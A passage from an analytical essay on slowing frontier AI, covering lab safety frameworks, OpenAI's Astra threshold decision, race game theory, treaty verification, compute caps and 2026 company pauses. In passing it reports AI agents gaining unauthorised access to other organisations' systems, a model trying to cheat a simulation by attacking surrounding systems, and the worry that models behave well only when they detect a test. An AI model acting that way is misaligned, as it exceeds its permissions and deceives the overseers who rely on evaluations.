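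Such a limit could give more warning than a test of dangerous abilities, because engineers can estimate a model's loss before they train it. But Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Developers measure perplexity on different data, a score doesn't correspond to any particular task, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without improving its score. The last is a serious problem for a trigger, because a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at hacking by improving how they reason.

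### If-then commitments and competitors

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) popularised if-then commitments, which tie test results to action. Each is a promise to take a specific protective step if a model shows a specific ability. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get that help from it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on the promise.

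The same feature makes the promise easy to give, because a company gives up nothing until a model shows the ability. By then the company may be in a close race and regret its promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. In February 2026 it removed the pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. That could well be true, but under the new policy a pause is least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

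OpenAI has a similar provision. Its framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. It may do so only if

- it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

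Rodriguez's summary, that OpenAI says it might have to cut corners if someone else does, leaves out the conditions. These rule out a secret change or a race to the very bottom. But OpenAI itself judges whether the first condition holds, and the last one ties its standard to that of its least careful serious rival. If every company adopted the clause, a single company without it could lead all the others to lower their standards. Mengesha credits a comparable provision at Anthropic for being conditional and open, but calls it a relaxation of commitments that does nothing to reduce harm.

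Companies have other reasons to keep their promises vague. Mengesha argues that clear triggers limit what managers can do under competitive pressure and weaken a company's position in negotiations with regulators. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that requiring OpenAI's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk would be right for any level of danger and so doesn't explain what a particular level requires.

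### What happened when Astra reached the threshold

The best test of an if-then commitment so far came in August 2026. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

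OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in February. Events then moved quickly:

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It introduced stricter controls and paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet them.
- On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and so was a significant amount of other work on Astra.
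- On 28 August it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September it released the model, limiting access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

The commitment worked in several ways. OpenAI told the public the day after it reached its conclusion, acted on a suspicion rather than waiting for proof, and accepted delays to its research. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She thinks slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period.

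It is less clear that OpenAI did what its framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI paused only some of the development of Astra. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the stricter standards by 7 August, so only work that fell short of them had to stop. That reading is plausible, but nobody outside the company had the authority to accept or reject it. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, when it probably already had such a model, it still described the update as future work.

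OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause largely to the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. Without that attack, the test results might have led to a milder response.

OpenAI gave detailed reasons for the release. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. OpenAI also set up a simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around its task. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The released version has further protections, including monitors that can stop an agent partway through a task. OpenAI accepted that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also argues that defenders need models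 like Astra to find flaws before attackers do.

The refusal rate is fairly strong evidence, because people trying to misuse a model send the same kind of requests as the testers did. But a determined attacker can try many times, so the result depends heavily on the other layers. The simulation is weaker evidence, because a model that recognised the simulation might behave well only there. Rodriguez claims that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI maintains that no single layer has to be perfect. But a layer that depends on the model's good behaviour and one that depends on catching bad behaviour can fail together when the model is hard to test and its reasoning is hard to monitor.

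A few days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Each company judged its own models by its own standards, so an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic's models were safer or its threshold for pausing was higher. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

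Astra's case also gives a measured lead time of about seven months, the gap between OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity and its first Critical one. If reaching High had been the trigger to prepare for Critical, there would have been enough time to harden OpenAI's research computers, which took weeks once the company made it a priority, but not enough for any law that takes a year.

Rodriguez's more basic objection to such checkpoints is that a model that fails one already exists, so thieves could steal it or it could try to escape. OpenAI's framework partly meets this objection by requiring extreme caution with models that the company forecasts will become Critical, as well as those that already have. The weaker the forecasts, the more the company has to rely on catching such models during training.

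### Holding a company to its own threshold

California has made some of these promises legally enforceable. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A violation could bring fines of millions of dollars, which is little for a company with billions in revenue, but a public ruling that it had broken its safety commitments might harm it more.

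In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document linking its safety practices to California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of those practices, so a legal duty now supports part of what began as a voluntary promise. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the state generally can't punish a company for raising its threshold, though it can punish one for ignoring it.

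Rodriguez would have an auditor or government body set and enforce the thresholds. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, calls for shared thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

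## Why rival companies and states struggle to slow down, and what could bind them

OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards reflects a collective action problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and staff. Within one country, the government can solve this with a law that applies to every company. No authority can do the same for the United States and China, so premise 3 depends mainly on whether rival states could bind themselves.

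### When racing is the best choice

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a simple game in which two sides, A and B, each choose whether to build powerful AI. A side that builds loses one unit. If it builds alone, it takes everything the other side has, worth ten units. If both build, neither gains on the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance that AI destroys everything, in which case each side loses ten units. When that chance is 10 per cent, the average payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

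| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| **A builds** | 7, −10 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B holds back (7 rather than 0) or builds (−2 rather than −10). The same is true for B, so both build and each gets −2, though each would have gotten 0 if both had held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

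At a 50 per cent chance of ruin, the payoffs change.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one could leave to catch a hare. A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to build if B builds. Neither side wants to cheat, but each needs assurance that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same.

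In Grace's game, racing is always best when the chance of ruin is below 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, it is best only if the other side is likely to race. Above 90 per cent, nobody should build even if a rival does. As the chance of ruin rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

Grace emphasises that the numbers in her game are invented, but the result depends heavily on her choice to make losing to a rival as bad as extinction. If the winner takes only five units from the loser instead of ten, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of extinction is about 27 per cent instead of 45. So restraint is favoured by the belief that powerful AI would probably be disastrous whoever built it, and by the belief that a rival's victory would be much less bad than that disaster. Whether the loser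 gives up five units or ten, an official who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one who accepts Geoffrey Irving's 50 per cent is in a stag hunt.

Two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts the chance of ruin at 10 per cent and B puts it at 60. A will build regardless of what B does. B knows this and expects a payoff of −7 from building and −10 from holding back, so B builds too, despite thinking that ruin is more likely than not. Inspections wouldn't solve this, because A wants to build even if it is sure that B won't, but evidence of danger that both sides trusted might solve it. Premise 1 gives premise 3 some support, because the harder it is to forecast what AI will do, the easier it is for one side to remain optimistic.

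Racing isn't always the best choice, even when the danger is low. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half the benefit of one side's safety work also goes to the other. In her example, AI that isn't aligned with human aims has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The other side still does best by putting everything into safety. This reduces its chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero, but it makes the rival's AI much safer. The result depends on the rival using the safety research.

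### More rivals, less safety

Companies can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

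Each team lowers its safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. When nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, the result is:

chance of disaster = 1 − *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

The number of teams is *n*. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range of ability among teams is *µ*, and at 1, ability can matter as much as dropping every precaution. If *µ* is at least *e* × *n*, the teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. The table uses the model's formulas with *µ* set at 1.

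| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no abilities are known | Disaster if all abilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing where each team stands. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team that doesn't know its position gains less on average from cutting them. Published benchmark scores may therefore make the AI race more dangerous by showing companies how close their rivals are.

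That isn't a good argument against inspections, because the model doesn't include agreements, and inspections would tell each side whether the other was keeping one. The model also assumes that someone always builds the AI and that only the first to do so matters. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could avoid the result by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims. Their percentages are best read as showing how strong the pressure to cut corners could get, rather than as forecasts.

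The pressure not to pause could increase as AI takes over AI research. Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if AI could do all of a competitor's research, it might do several months' worth during the pause and get better at research as it went. If progress sped up that much, a company would give up more by pausing in 2028 than in 2026, which is a reason to negotiate early.

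### Cannot, will not and not yet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the best-known general argument that the present world order can't restrain a dangerous technology. He calls that order the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

1. States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal.
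2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves this condition. A race to build dangerous AI fits one type of danger he describes, in which powerful states have reasons to do something ruinous even though nobody wants that outcome.

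Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculation had given a 1 per cent chance and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and might have decided to test the bomb anyway.

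He also doubts that states would cooperate in time once a danger became obvious. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew they could be destroyed at any moment, yet after decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament. Governments need time to argue about whether a treaty is necessary, negotiate it and build the institutions to carry it out, and they may not have that time with a new technology.

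This supports a weaker claim than premise 3. Bostrom describes a world where the capacity for cooperation is limited and unreliable, but not absent. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. He thinks it is hopeless to stop technological progress in general, but he favours holding back particularly dangerous research while speeding up protective research.

The claim that "no current world order can slow AI" could mean that slowing it is impossible, that governments don't want to slow it, or that they don't yet have the tools. The right response depends on which of these is true. If slowing AI is impossible, governments should put all their effort into preparation. If they are unwilling, evidence or public pressure may change their minds. If they lack inspection equipment, engineers can develop it.

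Most arguments for premise 3 are about unwillingness to slow down. Mint summarises the usual objection to a pause as the United States and China each being desperately afraid of falling behind. Fear can be a powerful motive, but it can change. Grace suggests that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

Rivals' unwillingness to slow down can still be as effective an obstacle as impossibility. In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to slow down is rational, so appeals to goodwill won't overcome it. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes four ways a race could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the sides destroy each other's ability to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. It presents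 the last three as catastrophic. A government that agreed with this assessment would have a strong reason to seek a treaty, but would need to persuade its rivals before the race ended in one of those three ways.

### Chips, licences and inspections

Advanced AI chips give governments something physical to control. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre would use this bottleneck to enforce hard limits on the computation that companies use to train and run AI, partly by building security features like those in phones into the chips.

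The most detailed proposal for a halt is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

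- No one could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free of both requirements.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.
- States would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

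The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models. People could keep using existing AI.

The limit on chips roughly matches the limits on training. An H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. But a thousand chips hidden in a warehouse would reach 10^24 in only 12 days. The treaty therefore depends on finding almost all the chips that already exist. The coalition would look for them through sales records, electricity use, informants, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections.

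A country that paused alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. They believe the treaty they propose would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it right away, but admit that the political will doesn't exist.

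Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about the technology. An inspector would have to check that companies trained and used their models as they claimed, that the models have the properties the rules require, that every known data centre is accounted for, and that there are no hidden ones. They find six largely separate ways to do this:

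- security features inside AI chips that keep a record of what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary spying.

The last three could start with relatively little preparation. The first three still need substantial research, and until that is done, determined cheats could probably get around them.

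Suppose each of the three methods that rely on people has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent. But a small, loyal and well-guarded team might defeat all of them, and then three methods would be little better than one. The technical methods would be valuable because they don't depend on anyone talking.

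The draft treaty also needs more verification than Baker and colleagues think states could achieve. They consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Verifying projects of that size is enough to check rules on today's largest training runs, such as a requirement to test a model before releasing it widely, but a run of 10^24 operations can be hundreds of times smaller. An agreement to license the largest runs is therefore much closer to being verifiable than an agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence.

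### How long a computing cap would last

Any limit on computation gets weaker as researchers find ways to get the same results with less computation. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a model that now needs all the computation the limit allows will need only a tenth as much after ln 10 / ln *g* years. The table covers the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed.

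| Yearly growth in efficiency | A tenth of the cap is enough after | A hundredth is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

The draft treaty requires no approval for training runs below a hundredth of its upper limit. If efficiency triples each year, then in about four years a developer could train today's largest permitted model without telling anyone. By then, a model that now takes 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, would also be legal to train.

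To compensate, the coalition could lower the cap by two-thirds each year if efficiency tripled annually, or by five-sixths if it rose sixfold. After a few years, the rules would apply to computers in universities and small businesses, which are much harder to monitor than large data centres. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason. But limits on research would be harder to verify than limits on chips, which inspectors can count, because a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads.

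These calculations probably overstate how quickly a strict cap would fail, because the efficiency gains date from years when companies had more and more chips for experiments. Under a cap that also covered experiments, researchers would test fewer ideas and efficiency would grow more slowly, though nobody knows by how much.

Even a fixed cap on training compute would slow AI progress. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and efficiency threefold. Together, these gains make the largest training runs about 13 times as effective each year, or 3.8 doublings. With compute fixed, only the efficiency gain would remain, at 1.6 doublings a year. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, the cap would reduce progress from 4.8 doublings a year to 2.6. By this measure, a fixed cap would roughly halve the pace of progress, which would not stop AI but would give people substantially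 more time to prepare.

### What made earlier restraints hold or fail

Proposed AI treaties borrow from older ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, takes principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy and the genetic modification of people. Such restraint is common, but it has worked best under conditions that AI only partly meets.

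Restraint is easiest when people give up little. In 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules that varied with the risk. The field was small, a few public agencies paid for much of the work, and nobody yet had a large business to protect. The pause was also short and had a clear way to end.

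Human cloning has stayed off-limits for much longer. Many countries ban it, though a United Nations declaration against it isn't binding, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned baby. Grace sees this as evidence that countries can converge on caution without a treaty, even when they might gain from the technology. But animal cloning often fails or produces sick offspring, and a state that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit, whereas AI companies already have tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

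The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that states can restrain a profitable industry. It has eliminated almost all production of CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A few large companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries switch. Governments tightened the limits as the science improved. States could use access to chips as similar leverage in an AI treaty, but a company that gives up a more capable AI model has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

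Cheating on the Montreal Protocol leaves traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists attributed much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Training a large model leaves no such clear trace, although a data centre's buildings and electricity use are hard to hide.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Cheating was easy to conceal because the treaty had no inspectors and the laboratories could pass for civilian ones. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and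 Russia admitted to it in 1992. This supports Baker and colleagues' view that insiders can expose cheating, but the defection came more than fifteen years after the treaty was signed, which is a reason not to rely on them.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed case. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Bostrom gives some of the credit to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. It also helped that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries without the bomb access to civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

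Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. They are right about finished models, which anyone can copy once they are public. But training a new frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips, so the comparison with uranium is closer for training than they acknowledge.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model in another respect. It mainly restrained countries that didn't have the bomb, while the two leading nuclear powers built up about 70,000 warheads between them. A treaty to slow AI would have to restrain the leaders. A better precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They were bitter rivals, so such a treaty evidently doesn't require trust. But the missiles were a small part of their arsenals, and the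 United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

Rival states can therefore limit a dangerous technology when they can see whether the other side is complying and the limit leaves them reasonably secure. For AI, an agreement to test and license the largest models comes closest to meeting both conditions. A complete halt would require far more of states than any of these agreements did, and cheating would be harder to detect.

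### The case against enforced slowing

Some people think states could slow AI but shouldn't. One objection is that enforcement would concentrate power. Under the draft treaty, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would decide who could train which models, and governments would police some kinds of research. Whoever controls AI chips gains influence over much of the economy, because chips have a huge range of legitimate uses, unlike uranium, which is useful for little besides weapons and electricity. Bostrom warns that if a bad ideology or special interest captured a world government, there might be no rival system left to show that a better way was possible.

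Baker and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by limiting inspections to large-scale computing, protecting confidential data, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips themselves. These safeguards would suit a system that licenses a few dozen large data centres, but they would be much less effective for a treaty that limits anyone to 16 chips and restricts what researchers may study.

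Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but think the present race is more likely to do so. They have a point, because a single company or state that won the race could also gain enormous power. But that may never happen, whereas the treaty would create new surveillance powers from the start.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Grace's own list of precedents includes a case where caution may have been harmful. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

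A rough calculation shows how many lives could be lost by delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent one death in 20, a figure invented for this example, each year of delay would mean 3 million more deaths, or 0.04 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only those lives, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. A 30-year delay would have to lower it by about 1.1 points. Anyone who shares Irving's estimate would readily accept either delay, provided it really makes AI safer.

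A poorly enforced treaty could hold back careful developers while the least careful carried on, the same concern that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. An American official could also reasonably suspect that whistleblower programmes would expose his own country's cheating sooner than China's, because an American engineer who knew of a secret project would find it much easier to talk to a journalist than a Chinese engineer would. Technical verification methods would reduce this imbalance, which is a strong reason to fund their development before anyone signs a treaty.

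A cap on training compute could also make the danger worse when it ended. If the compute available for the largest training runs kept growing at its recent rate during a three-year cap, lifting the cap overnight could let those runs suddenly use 64 to 125 times as much compute, leaving little time to study models of intermediate size. The jump might be smaller, because chipmakers would probably have built fewer chips under the cap. Governments could also raise the cap in steps, but each would have to trust the others not to skip a step.

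## What was slowed in 2026, and what was not

The race models suggest that a leading developer won't slow down alone. In mid-2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed some of their work on new models by weeks without a government order, and Musk had endorsed the idea of slowing down.

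| When | Step | Kind | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of AI companies ask for tools to pace AI | Statement | Nothing |
| August | OpenAI pauses one kind of training for two weeks | Voluntary act | Some development |
| August | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments for several weeks | Voluntary act | Some development |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Voluntary act | Development |
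| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary act | Release |
| September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary promise | Nothing |
| November | Anthropic discloses a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining | Voluntary act | Development |
| November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Voluntary act | Release |
| November | OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence | Statement | Nothing |

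Under premise 3, only the steps that held back development count as slowing. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one, while outsiders cannot study it. Anthropic was in this position in the autumn. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, and that such models drove the company's faster progress.

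### The July letter and the first pauses

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case people needed them later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They didn't ask anyone to slow down. They said nobody had slowed down first because every company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone.

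The signatories therefore accepted that premise 3 was true at the time, but thought people could change that. Signing a letter is easy, but it may still have helped, because one obstacle to slowing down is not knowing whether rivals would do the same. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it widely known that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

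The pauses began the next month, after AI agents from several companies gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused one kind of training while it decided what to do about GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On 31 August Anthropic announced it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks.

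OpenAI's August pause came closest to being a legal duty, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its safety framework, though only until OpenAI changes the framework.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and because he feared what misbehaving agents could do once they became more capable.

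He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative. He argued that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, they could use it to greatly reduce the risk.

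Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. The second might require limited antitrust exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, since rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

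OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, as The Indian Express reports, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Huang's opposition isn't surprising, because AI companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down.

The support didn't immediately change what companies released. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". This is consistent with the essay, where Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. But it makes the promise hard to test, because a company could follow almost any release schedule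 and still be moving more slowly than it could.

Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. This pause covered more of its frontier work than the one in August. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six or seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so the September pause was either fairly short or affected only models further from release.

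### The two statements of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation. According to Mynavi News, the law would include the following:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and officials could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
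- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
- Officials could block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period would slow development directly, while the power to block a model would slow it only when a company's safety work fell behind. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei also considered limiting the compute companies use to make models more capable, but preferred the fifth principle. That principle would not weaken as efficiency improves, as a compute limit would, but it requires tests that show officials what a model can do.

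The first three principles would mostly produce information. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports them but doubts they would constrain an unwilling company. A developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and Anthropic already has a safety framework for SB 53 separate from its main policy. He also thinks evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

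METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but that METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. The study is separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But if evaluators checking a promise to slow down worked under similar terms, rivals would learn the verdict but could not check it.

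Amodei also said Anthropic had already delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

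Two other measures affected finished models. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also began testing a 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier can help with research on making its successors more capable, with an exemption for safety and security work. The wait addresses a weakness of the release pause, which does not restrict how the company itself uses its models.

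A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Brockman published a statement in which OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

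The most important missing detail is enforcement. UA.News observes that Amodei wanted Congress to give agencies the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI didn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI was more specific in May 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier models improved each year, backed by an international body that could inspect them. Three and a half years later, there is no such limit or inspection body.

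### What governments agreed to

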